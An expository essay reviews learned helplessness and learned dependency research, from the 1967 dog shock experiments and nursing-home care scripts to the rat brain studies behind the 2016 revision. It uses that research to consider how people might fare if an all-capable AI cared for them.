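# Learned helplessness and dependency-supporting care, and what they predict for people cared for by all-capable AI

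## The concepts of control, helplessness and learned dependency

Learned helplessness and learned dependency are two psychological explanations of why people or animals stop doing things they can still do. Research on learned helplessness began in the 1960s with laboratory experiments on dogs. Research on learned dependency grew out of observations of old people and their carers in nursing homes.

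A dog stands in a box divided by a barrier, and the floor starts to give it electric shocks. Most dogs run about until they scramble over the barrier, which ends the shock, and within a few trials they jump promptly. But the day before, this dog had received a series of shocks it could not stop. It runs about for half a minute, then lies down and whines until the shock ends by itself. The dog is physically able to jump. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, report that when someone opened the door on the far side at the end of a session, such a dog would often bound across to get out.

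In a nursing home, an aide puts an old woman's arms into her cardigan and buttons it, though she could do it herself, slowly. Much the same thing happens at meals. *The distinctiveness of human aging II* (Dannefer, Kelley and Okunade, 2026) retells an example from a well-run American home, where Janet Gelein, a nurse practitioner doing research, was spoon-feeding a resident called Emily and began to wonder whether Emily needed it. Gelein closed her hand around Emily's and guided the spoon a few times, then set the pudding in front of her. Emily ate the whole dish on her own. When the staff heard about this, they answered, "yes, we know, but we don't have time."

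The dog and the woman on the bed are both able to act but don't, and the way others have treated them may well be the reason. Whether it is right to call them helpless depends on what their actions had been achieving, so answering that question requires an exact definition of control.

### Control as a difference between two probabilities

Martin Seligman and Steven Maier started this work as graduate students in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. Two older students there, Russell Leaf and J. Bruce Overmier, had found by accident that dogs given shocks in one apparatus later failed to learn an easy escape in another. In 1967 Overmier and Seligman suggested that "learned helplessness" might be the cause, and in the same year Seligman and Maier proposed that the dogs' lack of control over the shocks caused the failure. Seligman later turned to positive psychology,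 the study of what makes lives go well, and Maier to the neuroscience of stress.

As Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, recall, the behaviourist psychology of the time had no room for such an idea. Behaviourists held that animals learn responses, and that a response grows stronger when something good, such as the end of a shock, follows it closely in time. On that view only one number matters, the probability of the outcome given the act, or p(outcome | act). Maier and Seligman argued that animals are also sensitive to a second number, the probability of the outcome when they do not act, p(outcome | no act). The difference between the two is the contingency:

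contingency = p(outcome | act) − p(outcome | no act)

An act gives control over an outcome when the outcome's probability depends on whether the act is performed. If the probability is the same either way, the outcome is independent of the act. If this is true of every available act, the outcome is uncontrollable.

An invented example shows why the second number is needed. Two nursing-home residents each have a call button. Over 100 hours, each resident presses the button in 50 hours and does not press it in the other 50.

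| | Nurse comes in hours with a press | Nurse comes in hours without a press | Contingency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident A | 40 of 50 (0.8) | 5 of 50 (0.1) | 0.7 |
| Resident B | 40 of 50 (0.8) | 40 of 50 (0.8) | 0 |

If the residents noticed only what happened after they pressed, their experience would be identical, since a nurse came four times out of five. But A's button summons the nurse, while B's nurse comes on her rounds whether or not B presses. A creature that took no account of what happens when it does nothing could never tell an act that causes an outcome from one that only coincides with it. Baratta and colleagues regard this as the foundational difference between their view and the behaviourist one.

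Maier and Seligman plot p(outcome | act) on the horizontal axis of a square and p(outcome | no act) on the vertical axis. At (1.0, 0), the animal gets the reward every time it acts and never otherwise. At (0, 1.0), it gets the reward only when it does not act, which is also complete control, although the contingency is −1. At (0.5, 0.2), it gets the reward half the time when it acts and a fifth of the time when it does not, a contingency of 0.3. Along the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, what the animal does has no effect on whether it gets the reward.

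At one end of the diagonal, (0, 0), the outcome never occurs, and at the other, (1.0, 1.0), it always does. By this definition, someone who receives everything regardless of what she does has as little control over it as someone who receives nothing. The person who receives everything is obviously better off, but the definition does not measure welfare.

Control in this sense is also a fact about the surroundings. A person may have control without noticing it, or believe she has control when she doesn't. Resident B, for example, could easily believe that her button gives her control. Maier and Seligman distinguished the objective condition from what the animal learns about it because their theory was about how the first leads to the second.

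The two probabilities are harder to interpret outside the laboratory. An experimenter who builds the apparatus knows that a difference between them comes from the act. In a nursing home, a resident might ask for help mainly when she sees an aide already on the way. Help would then be more likely when she asked than when she didn't, even though her asking didn't cause the difference.

### Reinforcement, noncontingent events and habit

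A reinforcer is an outcome that makes the act before it more likely to happen again. A hungry rat presses a lever more if pressing brings food, and a shocked rat presses more if pressing ends the shock. Reinforcement is continuous if the outcome follows every press and partial if it follows only some. In extinction, presses stop producing the outcome, and the animal usually presses less and less. All three procedures can be described along the horizontal axis alone, where experimenters did most of their work before the 1970s. Attention from another person can also be a reinforcer, and the theory of learned dependency relies on this.

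An event is noncontingent if it is equally likely whatever the animal or person does. In Pavlov's procedure, the standard example, a tone sounds, food or shock follows, and nothing the animal does changes either. Noncontingent events can be predictable and pleasant, like a meal that arrives at noon every day regardless of anyone's behaviour.

A habit is an act that a familiar situation triggers because the act worked there many times before. It continues without any check on whether it still works, as when someone reaches for the light switch during a power cut. Goal-directed learning tracks whether the act causes its outcome, so behaviour changes soon after the contingency does. Baratta and colleagues draw on a similar distinction when they suggest that psychological therapy should look to people's cognitions of control rather than to habits of control. The distinction also matters for the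 woman on the bed, who may wait for the aide because she has found that waiting brings help, or because she has waited every morning for two years. If the staff began to respond differently, waiting out of habit would probably be slower to change.

### What helplessness requires

Learned helplessness is a failure to escape, or to try to escape, that follows events an animal could not control but does not follow identical events it could control. The second condition matters most because a dog that lies down after a series of shocks might be hurt, exhausted or frightened. Only a comparison with a dog that received the same shocks but could turn them off shows that control made the difference.

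Maier and Seligman originally proposed that the animal learns that the outcome is independent of its actions, and expects this to remain true elsewhere. It therefore has less reason to try, and if it does try and succeeds, the earlier lesson makes it harder to learn that its action worked. In 2016 they reversed part of this account, concluding that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged aversive events, and that what an animal learns is that it has control. The word "learned" in the name no longer fits the theory well, but the definition still holds because it covers only which experiences lead to passivity, not how they do so.

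### What dependency requires

Margret Baltes (1939–1999), a psychologist of ageing, approached passivity differently, by asking what old people's carers did immediately after a resident behaved dependently and after a resident managed alone. Her book *The many faces of dependency in old age* (Baltes, 1996) includes a chapter on her research programme on learned dependency. *The behavior system of dependency in the elderly* (Baltes and Wahl, 1992), a chapter she had published earlier with her colleague Hans-Werner Wahl, treats dependency as a system of behaviour in interaction with the people around the old person.

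Baltes found that carers regularly responded to dependent behaviour with attention and help, a pattern she called the dependency-support script. They mostly did not respond to independent behaviour, which she called the independence-ignore script. The result is learned dependency, in which dependent behaviour persists because it reliably brings help and social contact.

The same two probabilities describe this case, with different values. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the outcome is ten minutes of an aide's company, and that each morning the resident either asks for help with her clothes or dresses herself. When she asks, company follows nine times in ten. When she dresses herself, it follows once in ten, because the aide looks in, sees that she is fine and goes on to the next room. The contingency between asking and company is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8. Because these are her only two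 choices, the contingency for dressing herself is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. The aide means only to leave a capable woman in peace, but the resident loses most of her company for the day when she dresses herself.

So the dog's passivity and the resident's dependence need not have the same cause. Nothing the dog did had any effect on the shocks. The resident does have control, because asking for help works very well, and she has correctly learned to ask rather than do things for herself, which gets no response.

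We would therefore expect helpless and dependent people to behave differently. A helpless person would stop trying in general, including asking for help, while a dependent person would keep asking, perhaps with some skill, but stop using her other abilities. A helpless person needs to experience her actions having effects, whereas the obvious first step in treating dependency is to change what the carers respond to.

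Real care can contain both conditions at once. Dannefer and colleagues describe the dependency-support script as treating old people as in need of care whether or not the need exists, and add that the treatment may then create the need. If an aide in a care home dresses everyone at half past seven, a resident is at the (1.0, 1.0) end of the diagonal for the outcome "being dressed", because she will have her clothes on by eight whether she tries or not. Her requests may still have a large effect on another outcome, "the aide's company". It therefore makes more sense to ask about control over a particular outcome, and the acts that could affect it, than to say that a person or an institution has or lacks control as a whole.

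### Excess disability

Both explanations matter mainly when people are able to do more than they do. Excess disability is the loss of function beyond what a person's underlying impairment accounts for. Gerontologists trace the term to Kahn, writing in the 1960s, and to Elaine Brody and her colleagues, who applied it in 1971 to old people with mental impairments. Suppose a resident's dementia prevents her from choosing her clothes but not from putting them on. If she does neither, her failure to put them on is excess disability.

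The term "excess disability" is still used in dementia care. Hanniffy and Kelly (2025), in *Using Behavioural Skills Training with Healthcare Staff to Promote Greater Independence*, write that it arises when disempowerment and a restricted idea of what people with dementia can do give them fewer chances to function as well as they can. They also describe how a person's motivation can fade as her actions bring fewer rewards, even though rewards are still available.

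Excess disability measures the gap but doesn't identify its cause. Learned dependency and helplessness can both produce it, and so can a sedative that leaves a man too unsteady to dress. Lack of practice is another cause, and is easily confused with learning. *Designing technology to support greater participation of people living with dementia*, a 2024 study, describes "overhelping", in which a carer takes over a whole activity although the person may still be able to do part of it. One professional interviewed for the study spoke of relatives who drop off groceries. The person then no longer walks to the shop, and loses the exercise and the conversation. She can become less able to make the trip because she has stopped making it, even if she has learned nothing about what her actions achieve.

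The gap is also hard to measure, because nobody can directly observe what abilities the impairment alone would have left. A carer who sees a resident fail to feed herself cannot tell from that whether the cause is the dementia or years of being fed. Gelein found out about Emily by giving her the spoon. A success like this shows that the person can do one task on one day, but a failure is much less informative, since a person who has not fed herself for years may need more than one attempt.

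### Why these ideas apply to an all-capable AI

An all-capable AI is a hypothetical system that can do every task for people at least as well as they can themselves. Nobody has lived under the care of one, so predictions about how people would fare have to come from related cases. The two lines of research are useful because they correspond to two ways such a system could look after someone.

An all-capable AI could supply everything unasked. The person would then receive food, shelter, entertainment and whatever else the system provided whether or not she acted, which would put her at the (1.0, 1.0) end of the diagonal. Baratta and colleagues recall that Seligman and Maier did not at first think it important that shock is stressful, and predicted that food arriving regardless of what an animal did would interfere with later learning much as uncontrollable shock does.

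The system could instead wait for requests and fulfil each one. The contingency between asking and receiving would then be close to 1, and the person would have more control over her circumstances than almost anyone alive has now. Asking would get her everything that doing a task herself would, sooner and better. This is close to the nursing home Baltes described, except that the old woman's requests also brought her human company. That difference could matter a good deal, and whether an AI's attention would reinforce asking in the same way is a separate empirical question.

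## Experiments with inescapable shock and noise

The dogs that first puzzled Leaf and Overmier had gone through Pavlovian conditioning, with a tone before each of 64 shocks. To find out whether the tone mattered, Overmier and Seligman left it out in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding* (1967). They strapped each dog into a cloth hammock with its legs hanging through four holes, and taped electrodes to its hind feet. One group of eight received 64 five-second shocks, about a minute and a half apart. The next day each dog had ten trials in the divided box, called a shuttle box, with the barrier at shoulder height. On each trial the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The dog could end the shock by jumping the barrier, or prevent it by jumping before it began. If the dog didn't jump, the trial ended 60 seconds after the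 lights had dimmed.

Eight dogs with no earlier shocks failed to escape on 16 of their 80 trials. The eight dogs that had been shocked in the hammock failed on 68, and five of them never escaped, so the tone was evidently not needed to produce this effect. Other groups, given either 640 or 64 half-second shocks, were also slower to jump than dogs with no earlier shocks.

Psychologists already had two explanations for results like this. The dogs might have grown used to shock and no longer minded it enough to jump, or they might have found some movement in the hammock, such as tensing a muscle, that made the shocks hurt less and later got in the way of jumping. Overmier and Seligman tested the first explanation by raising the current in the shuttle box by 40%, and the dogs still failed on 54 of 80 trials. To test the second, they paralysed dogs with the drug curare, so that the dogs could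 not learn any movement during the shocks, and kept them breathing on a ventilator. The next day these dogs failed on 47 of 80 trials, compared with 13 for dogs that had received the drug but no shocks.

Overmier and Seligman proposed learned helplessness at the end of this paper, and added that a high degree of control over the shocks might "immunize" a dog. They could not yet test this because none of their dogs had any control.

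### The triadic experiment

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) used a triadic design, which compares a group that can control an event, a group that receives the same event but can't control it, and an untreated group. Each group had eight dogs.

Dogs in the escape group lay in the hammock with a panel on either side of the head. Pressing a panel during a shock turned the shock off; otherwise it stopped after 30 seconds. All eight dogs learned to press over the 64 shocks, and they got faster. The yoked dogs had the same panels, but pressing did nothing, and most stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. Each yoked dog received 226 seconds of shock, the same as the average escape dog. Twenty-four hours later, the escape and yoked dogs each had ten trials in the shuttle box. The untreated dogs had the same ten trials without having been in the hammock.

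| Group | Mean time to respond | Mean failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Yoked | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| Untreated | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

The escape dogs did about as well as the untreated dogs, so the shocks alone had not stopped them from learning. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed on at least nine trials. The yoked group failed 58 times in total, so the other two dogs failed at most four times between them. A week later Seligman and Maier gave the six helpless dogs ten more trials, and five of them failed every time.

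Seligman and Maier set the length of each yoked dog's shock to the escape group's average on that trial. The two groups therefore received equal amounts of shock on average, though the amount varied among individual dogs. Later accounts often say, incorrectly, that each yoked dog had a partner whose presses ended the shocks for both.

A more serious worry is that they dropped two dogs from the escape group for never learning to press the panel. Such dogs might also have failed in the shuttle box, and they had no way to identify and remove similar dogs from the yoked group. One of the two dropped dogs later escaped normally in the shuttle box, and the other was too ill to test. Even if both had failed, two of ten dogs in the escape group would have been helpless, compared with six of eight in the yoked group.

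A third dog, from the yoked group, died during the treatment. This research is open to the ethical objection that the experimenters deliberately caused severe distress in animals that could not consent and stood to gain nothing. In a second experiment by Seligman and Maier, a dog that never escaped would have received 2,000 seconds of shock in the shuttle box alone. In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) suggested that the dogs' passivity might be related to maladaptive passivity in people, and any defence of the work has to rest on that kind of relevance to people. Researchers soon moved from dogs to rats, but much the same objection applies.

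The triadic design shows that control makes a difference, but not which group learned something important. Because the escape dogs behaved like untreated dogs, Seligman and Maier assumed that the yoked dogs had learned that they lacked control. Baratta and colleagues acknowledge that Seligman and Maier did not consider at the time the alternative they reached in 2016, that it was the escape dogs that had learned something.

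### Immunization and recovery

Seligman and Maier's second experiment tested whether earlier experience of control would protect a dog. On the first day, nine dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box, where they could escape the shocks. On the second day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock, and on the third they had 30 more trials in the shuttle box. Another nine dogs started in the hammock and then had 40 trials in the shuttle box. A third group of nine followed the first group's schedule but received no shocks in the hammock.

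Dogs that had started with escapable shock did about as well overall as dogs that had received no shock in the hammock, apart from a brief setback when they returned to the shuttle box. Dogs without that early experience failed much more often. The dogs that had started with escapable shock also pressed the useless panels more in the hammock, because they had learned earlier that they could end shock.

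To test whether any shock in the shuttle box would have had this effect, even shock the dog couldn't escape, Seligman and Maier gave nine more dogs inescapable shock there on the first day. These dogs were not protected and did not press the panels more.

The immunized dogs had practised the same jump they needed in the test, which might have explained their protection. Maier and Seligman describe an unpublished experiment by Maier and Rhoades that addressed this problem. Rats first learned to end shock by turning a small wheel with their paws. They then received inescapable shock in a restraining tube, and finally had to escape shock in a shuttle box. Turning a wheel is poor practice for running across a box, but these rats escaped faster than rats that had received inescapable shock in both earlier stages. The wheel training protected them only partially, but protection was complete when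 the early training took place in the shuttle box itself, as it had for the dogs.

Experiencing control can also reverse existing helplessness. Seligman, Maier and Geer removed the barrier from the shuttle box and used long leashes to pull three chronically helpless dogs from side to side during the shock, which ended when they crossed. The dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 pulls before they began to cross by themselves. All three kept escaping after the experimenters put the barrier back. Making escape possible had not been enough, because dogs that didn't jump couldn't learn that jumping ended the shock.

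### How common and how lasting the effect was

Between 1965 and 1969, the experimenters studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. About two thirds became helpless and the other third escaped normally, with almost no dogs in between. About 5% of several hundred dogs that had received no earlier shock in the laboratory also failed to learn to escape. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before the laboratory explained both the third that escaped and the 5% that didn't. The dogs were mongrels of unknown history, and some might already have learned that they could control events, or that they couldn't.

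The effect of a single session was short-lived. Overmier and Seligman tested separate groups of eight dogs at different intervals. The group tested after 24 hours failed on 57 of 80 trials, and the group tested after 48 hours failed on 18, close to the 16 for dogs with no earlier shock. But five of the six dogs that failed at 24 hours in Seligman and Maier's experiment were still failing a week later. With each failure in the shuttle box, they had in effect received another long shock that they did nothing to stop.

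Seligman and Groves found in 1970 that dogs were still helpless a week after several sessions of inescapable shock. Dogs raised in laboratory cages, with little chance to control anything, developed this lasting helplessness after only two sessions. This fits Maier and Seligman's guess about the mongrels and suggests that ordinary experience of control had protected many of them.

At first, rats seemed almost unaffected by earlier inescapable shock, which made little difference when they had to run across a shuttle box only once to end a shock. Seligman and Beagley (1975), in *Learned helplessness in the rat*, then varied the number of lever presses needed to end the shock. Rats that had received inescapable shock did as well as others when one press was enough, but did badly when they needed three. Maier and two colleagues found a similar result when rats had to cross the box and come back.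 Half of the rats that had received inescapable shock failed to learn this, while every untreated rat succeeded.

Rats run from shock almost automatically, so crossing a box once hardly tests whether they have learned anything. In 1975, Maier and Testa asked whether helpless rats failed harder tasks because the tasks took more effort or because the connection between act and relief was harder to notice. When the rats had to cross twice to end the shock, interrupting it for one second after the first crossing eliminated the helplessness, although the rats still had to run just as far. When the rats had to cross only once but relief was delayed by a second, the helplessness returned. Untreated rats coped with the delay.

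The effect's duration in rats is less clear. Maier and Seligman report that rats still failed a week after one session, whereas Baratta and colleagues say the effect lasts two or three days. Baratta and colleagues add that the original theory struggled to explain such a short effect, because an animal that has learned it has no control should remember this for longer. Maier and Seligman had already responded to this problem in 1976 by suggesting that an animal's earlier experiences of control might interfere with the memory.

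### The original theory and its three deficits

In the original theory, an animal's expectation of control matters more than the control it actually has. Maier and Seligman cite experiments by Glass and Singer in which students worked while hearing a very loud mixture of speech and the sounds of office machinery. Some had a button that would stop the noise, but the experimenters asked them not to use it. None pressed it, yet these students later performed as well as students who had controlled the noise.

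Maier and Seligman divided the effects of uncontrollable events into motivational, cognitive, and emotional deficits. They called reluctance to try the motivational deficit and difficulty learning from success the cognitive deficit.

The cognitive deficit was visible in the shuttle box. A dog with no earlier shocks might sit through the shock for a few trials, jump once by luck, and then jump every time. About a third of the dogs that had earlier received inescapable shock also jumped successfully after a few failures, but then went back to sitting through it. Miller and Seligman tested people by asking students to sort cards against the clock and secretly deciding which attempts would succeed. Students who had earlier heard noise they couldn't stop hardly changed their expectations after each success or failure, while other students changed theirs a good deal.

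The emotional deficit covers fear, stress and depression. Jay Weiss found that rats that could control their shocks had fewer and less severe stomach ulcers than yoked rats, which also lost more weight. A well-known 1958 study of monkeys had found the reverse, with ulcers in the "executive" monkeys that had control. But while Weiss assigned his rats at random, the experimenters in the monkey study gave control to the four monkeys that started pressing the lever first, and these may have been the most easily upset to begin with.

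The evidence for the emotional deficit is mixed. Baratta and colleagues list several effects of shock in rats that control over the shock does not reduce, including the rise in stress hormones and a weaker preference for sugar water. So control doesn't simply make shock less unpleasant.

### Rival explanations

The main early rivals held that inescapable shock changed how animals moved, and that the animals had learned nothing general about control.

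In 1974 Bracewell and Black proposed that struggling makes a shock hurt more, so the animal learns to keep still. A year earlier, Anisman and Waller had suggested that rats come to freeze when they have no way of coping. Both ideas can explain why escapable shock does no harm, since an animal that can turn the shock off has no need to keep still. The paralysed dogs are hard for Bracewell and Black to explain, because those dogs couldn't have been punished for moving. Bracewell and Black replied that the shocks might have reinforced activity in the dogs' brains that normally controls movement. Maier and Seligman objected that nobody had shown that such accidental reinforcement was possible.

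Maier had already tried a more direct test in 1970. He taught dogs to end a shock by keeping their heads almost perfectly still between panels, the opposite of what they would later need to do in the shuttle box. If learned stillness fully explained the failure to escape, these dogs should have failed at least as badly as their yoked partners. They were slow to start jumping, but all of them learned, while half of the yoked dogs still had not learned after 12 days of testing. A defender of the stillness explanation could argue that inescapable shock teaches a stronger form of stillness than Maier did, but would need evidence for it.

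Glazer and Weiss proposed a related alternative in 1976, learned inactivity. An animal thrashes about when a shock begins and then subsides, so if the shock ends while it is motionless, it may learn to be inactive even though its inactivity had no effect. Rosellini (1978), in *Inescapable shock interferes with the acquisition of an appetitive operant*, used yoked pairs of rats and an untreated group to test whether the effect of shock would carry over to working for food. Over the first ten lever presses, rats that had received inescapable shock took an average of about 26 minutes between presses, compared with 8 for their yoked partners and 9 for the untreated rats. They soon caught up, but took longer to do so when food arrived one second after each press instead of immediately.

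Rosellini wrote that he could not tell from his results whether the slower rats expected pressing not to work or had learned to be inactive. An earlier experiment he did with Seligman is harder to explain by inactivity. Rats that had received inescapable shock ran down an alley for food as well as other rats did, but when the food stopped coming, they were slower to jump out of the empty goal box. Maier and Testa's results are hard to explain with any account based on movement, because a one-second change in the timing of relief determined whether the rats failed, even though the movement they had to make stayed the same.

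Severe uncontrollable shock lowers the brain's supply of norepinephrine, a chemical messenger involved in movement, and Weiss and his colleagues also argued that this left the animals unable to move enough to learn to escape. Rats that swam for a few minutes in water at 2 °C, which depletes norepinephrine, failed in the shuttle box half an hour later, while rats that swam in warm water did not. The effect was gone after 48 hours, like the helplessness of dogs after a single session. Rats also got used to the stress, performing normally after 14 sessions of cold swimming or shock, whereas the theory of learned helplessness would predict that they get worse.

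Maier and Seligman accepted most of these results but thought they concerned a different effect from learned helplessness. Their own rats received 1-milliamp shocks for about an hour and were tested a day later. Weiss's group mostly measured norepinephrine immediately after 20 hours or more of shocks three or four times as strong. When Maier and a colleague repeated the cold swim, the rats were limp half an hour later but normal the next day. Seligman and Maier also separately repeated the milder shocks for ten days or more, and their rats still failed to escape.

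These replies were strong, although much of the evidence was unpublished work from Maier's and Seligman's own laboratories. They showed that norepinephrine depletion poorly explained failure a day after mild shock, but they did not rule out a role for norepinephrine, which Baratta and colleagues now count among the contributing brain systems.

### Noise and unsolvable problems in people

Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, adapted the dog experiment for 96 psychology students in Portland, Oregon. One third heard a loud, high tone 30 times and could stop it by pressing a button. Another third heard the tone but had a button that did nothing, and the rest went straight to the test. The test used a hand-operated "shuttle box" with a knob that slid along a channel. Sliding the knob to the correct end stopped the tone, and the correct end alternated from trial to trial.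 A red light came on five seconds before each tone.

Students with the useless button failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials. Those who had been able to stop it earlier failed on 13%, and those with no earlier noise on 11%. Hiroto called this a complete replication of the animal work, but it was a looser match because he had not equalised the noise between the groups. The students without control heard five seconds of it each time, while those who could stop it heard an average of 1.4 seconds. The two groups rated the tone as almost equally unpleasant, which makes extra stress a less likely explanation but doesn't exclude it.

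Hiroto had also chosen the students by their locus of control, which is how far people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Half were "internals", who tend to credit their own abilities, and half were "externals", who tend to credit luck or other people. He told half of each group that the hand task depended on skill and the other half that it was a guessing game. Externals, and students who thought they were guessing, responded more slowly and avoided fewer tones. Hiroto thought that inescapable noise, an external locus of control and the guessing instructions might all lead people to expect that their actions make no difference. But neither locus of control nor instructions changed how often students failed to stop the tone, which is how he defined helplessness.

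Hiroto and Seligman (1975) tested whether the effect would carry over between different activities. In four experiments, they gave students either inescapable noise or insoluble problems, in which every answer was equally likely to be called right. They then tested the students on either escaping noise or solving anagrams. Students given either treatment did worse on both kinds of test than students given escapable noise or soluble problems. The insoluble problems are particularly informative because they involved no pain or noise, although repeatedly being wrong is presumably unpleasant.

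Researchers could also use the anagrams to look for the cognitive deficit, since all 20 had their letters scrambled in the same order. In Miller and Seligman's version, students who weren't depressed needed about seven correct solutions in a row to spot the pattern after inescapable noise, and about four without any noise. Depressed students needed about seven even without noise. Results like these encouraged researchers to use helplessness as a laboratory model of depression, though the two groups could have been slow at the anagrams for different reasons.

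### Why people's explanations matter

In Hiroto's experiment, a recorded voice falsely told the students with the useless button that they could do something to stop the tone. After trying everything and failing, one student could reasonably conclude that the button was broken, and another that he was too stupid to find a solution other students would have found. Both would have learned that their presses did nothing, but they would expect quite different things from the next task.

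In an earlier human study, from 1971, Thornton and Jacobs gave students inescapable shock and then asked those who hadn't tried to escape why not. Sixty per cent answered that they had no control over the shocks, so there was no point. Maier and Seligman took this as clear support for their theory. But Hiroto pointed out that the experimenters had told these students beforehand that nothing they did would affect the shocks. The students may have believed this because they were told it, rather than because they learned it from the shocks.

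By the late 1970s it was also clear that helplessness in people didn't carry over from one task to another as reliably as the theory predicted. Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised the theory in 1978, proposing that the effect depends on how people explain their lack of control. They might attribute it to themselves or to circumstances, to something lasting or temporary, and to something that affects many situations or only one. The explanation "I'm stupid" is personal, lasting and general, so it gives a person reason to expect failure at anagrams too, while "that button was broken" does not. A nursing home resident whose requests achieve nothing might conclude that one aide is lazy, or that she herself is past being useful to anyone, and we would expect the second belief to do much more damage.

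The reformulation accounts for much of the variation, but it allows for so many explanations that it is harder to disprove unless researchers measure those explanations beforehand. Song and Vilares (2021), in *Assessing the relationship between the human learned helplessness depression model and anhedonia*, add that the theory is hard to test in animals, which cannot report why they think they failed.

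In their review, Song and Vilares find that studies in the 1970s and 1980s generally replicated the basic effect, with people doing worse at escaping and solving problems after uncontrollable events. They also find that the effect appears on some tests and not others, and that in some studies it disappears when the situation changes. They describe the effects of the laboratory procedure as transient, unlike depression, and say there is little evidence that it produces anhedonia, the loss of pleasure that is one of depression's main symptoms. Hiroto tested his students in the same room and session as the noise, so his experiment doesn't show how they behaved the next day.

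## Brain experiments behind the 2016 revision

The triadic experiments did not show whether the yoked dogs had learned that they lacked control or the escape dogs had learned that they had it. In 1991 Minor, Dess and Overmier argued that shock by itself makes animals passive unless they learn that they can control it. Maier and Seligman accepted this view in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016), after two decades of research on rats' brains. They conceded that experiments on behaviour alone could not have settled the question.

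Most of that research came from Maier's laboratory at the University of Colorado. The experiments tested whether something in the brain switches on when an animal lacks control, as the original theory implied, or when it has control.

### The wheel and the tail shock

In the method that Baratta and colleagues describe, a rat sits in a small box with a wheel in front of it and electrodes fixed to its tail, which sticks out of the back. Rats in one group can end each shock by turning the wheel with their front paws. Each of them has a yoked partner, whose wheel does nothing and whose shocks start and stop at the same moments as theirs. This matches the shocks more closely than the 1967 dog experiment did. A third group receives no shock.

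Shock suits this design because an experimenter can start and stop it instantly and rats learn to turn the wheel within minutes. It would be much harder to give one rat control over being restrained, or being attacked by a larger rat, while its partner went through exactly the same thing.

The later escape test has to take place somewhere quite different from where the rats were shocked, because a rat that freezes where it was hurt may simply be afraid of the place. In 2010, Greenwood, Strong and Fleshner gave some rats inescapable shock in the shuttle box, where escape was later tested, and gave others the same shock elsewhere. Reducing the rats' conditioned fear improved escape only in those shocked in the shuttle box.

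Failing to escape was only one after-effect of inescapable shock in rats. Maier and Seligman write that the rats also fought less, had lower social rank, avoided unfamiliar things and showed less interest in young rats. They learned new fears more readily and lost them more slowly. Most of these changes involved either weaker fight and flight or greater fear, so Maier's group looked for a part of the brain that could produce both.

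### Serotonin cells in the brainstem

The best candidate was the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. About a third of its cells produce serotonin, a chemical messenger, and send it to many other parts of the brain. This serotonin inhibits escape when it reaches the dorsal periaqueductal grey and increases fear when it reaches the amygdala. It also reaches the striatum, which animals need to learn how to escape.

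The researchers measured serotonin in awake, moving rats by taking samples through a fine probe in the raphe. Serotonin rose quickly in both shocked groups and stayed high in the yoked rats. In the rats with a working wheel, it fell sharply when they first learned to stop the shock, and it stayed down although the shocks continued. These measurements suggest that both kinds of shock excite the serotonin cells, and that control then reduces the cells' activity.

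Other experiments tested whether the serotonin cells caused the later behaviour. Rats did not become passive or unusually fearful if the experimenters had destroyed the dorsal raphe, or used a drug to keep its serotonin cells quiet during inescapable shock. Quietening the cells only during the later test also prevented both effects, as did blocking the receptors through which serotonin acted on other regions.

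The reverse experiment is harder to reconcile with the original theory. When researchers activated the serotonin cells with a drug and gave no shock, the rats later behaved as if they had received inescapable shock. These rats had not been through an uncontrollable event from which they could have learned that their actions were useless.

Baratta and colleagues give a role to the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of norepinephrine, as well as the raphe. Blocking the locus coeruleus's effect on the raphe prevents the failure to escape.

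### How control quietens the serotonin cells

The raphe is unlikely to detect on its own whether a rat has control. That would require comparing the two probabilities that define control, but a rat's raphe has only about 30,000 nerve cells and doesn't receive the necessary movement or sensory information.

Another possibility was that inescapable shock excites the raphe more strongly than escapable shock does. But researchers found that several of the regions that excite the raphe during stress, including the locus coeruleus, were equally active whether or not the rat had control. Something therefore had to be inhibiting the raphe's serotonin cells when the rat could stop the shock.

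Most of the raphe's direct input from the cortex comes from the medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and especially from its prelimbic part. These fibres mainly excite inhibitory cells in the raphe, which quieten nearby serotonin cells. To see whether rats use this pathway when they have control, Baratta and others injected the raphe with a dye that travels back along nerve fibres to the cells they come from. They then checked the labelled prefrontal cells for Fos, a protein that marks recent activity. Escapable shock had activated the labelled cells more than inescapable shock had.

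This was only a correlation, so Amat and others in Maier's group used drugs to silence the medial prefrontal cortex during shock and, in a later experiment, to activate it.

| Shock | Medial prefrontal cortex | Serotonin cells in the raphe | Behaviour in later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable | Normal | Quiet once the rat has control | Normal |
| Inescapable | Normal | Very active | Passive and fearful |
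| Escapable | Silenced | Very active | Passive and fearful |
| Inescapable | Silenced | Very active | Passive and fearful |
| Inescapable | Activated | Inhibited | Normal |
| None | Silenced | Unaffected | Normal |

The researchers silenced the cortex with muscimol, according to a 2026 review, *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*. Rats with a silenced cortex learned to turn the wheel as fast as other rats and kept ending their shocks. But control no longer protected them, and they later failed in the shuttle box as the yoked rats did.

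When experimenters used drugs to activate this part of the cortex during inescapable shock, rats later escaped well even though they had had no control over the shock. A rat's later behavior therefore depended on whether this part of its cortex was active during the shock. It is normally active when a rat has control, but the drugs changed its activity without changing the rat's control.

The silenced rats are the best evidence for the revision. They were succeeding on every trial, so they had no reason to learn that their actions made no difference, but they became helpless anyway. An animal evidently doesn't need to learn that it lacks control to become passive. These experiments don't show whether animals can also learn that they lack control, or whether learning it ever adds to their passivity.

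### What the default is

Maier and Seligman call passivity and heightened fear the default response to a prolonged aversive event, meaning the response an animal has if nothing in its brain restrains the serotonin cells.

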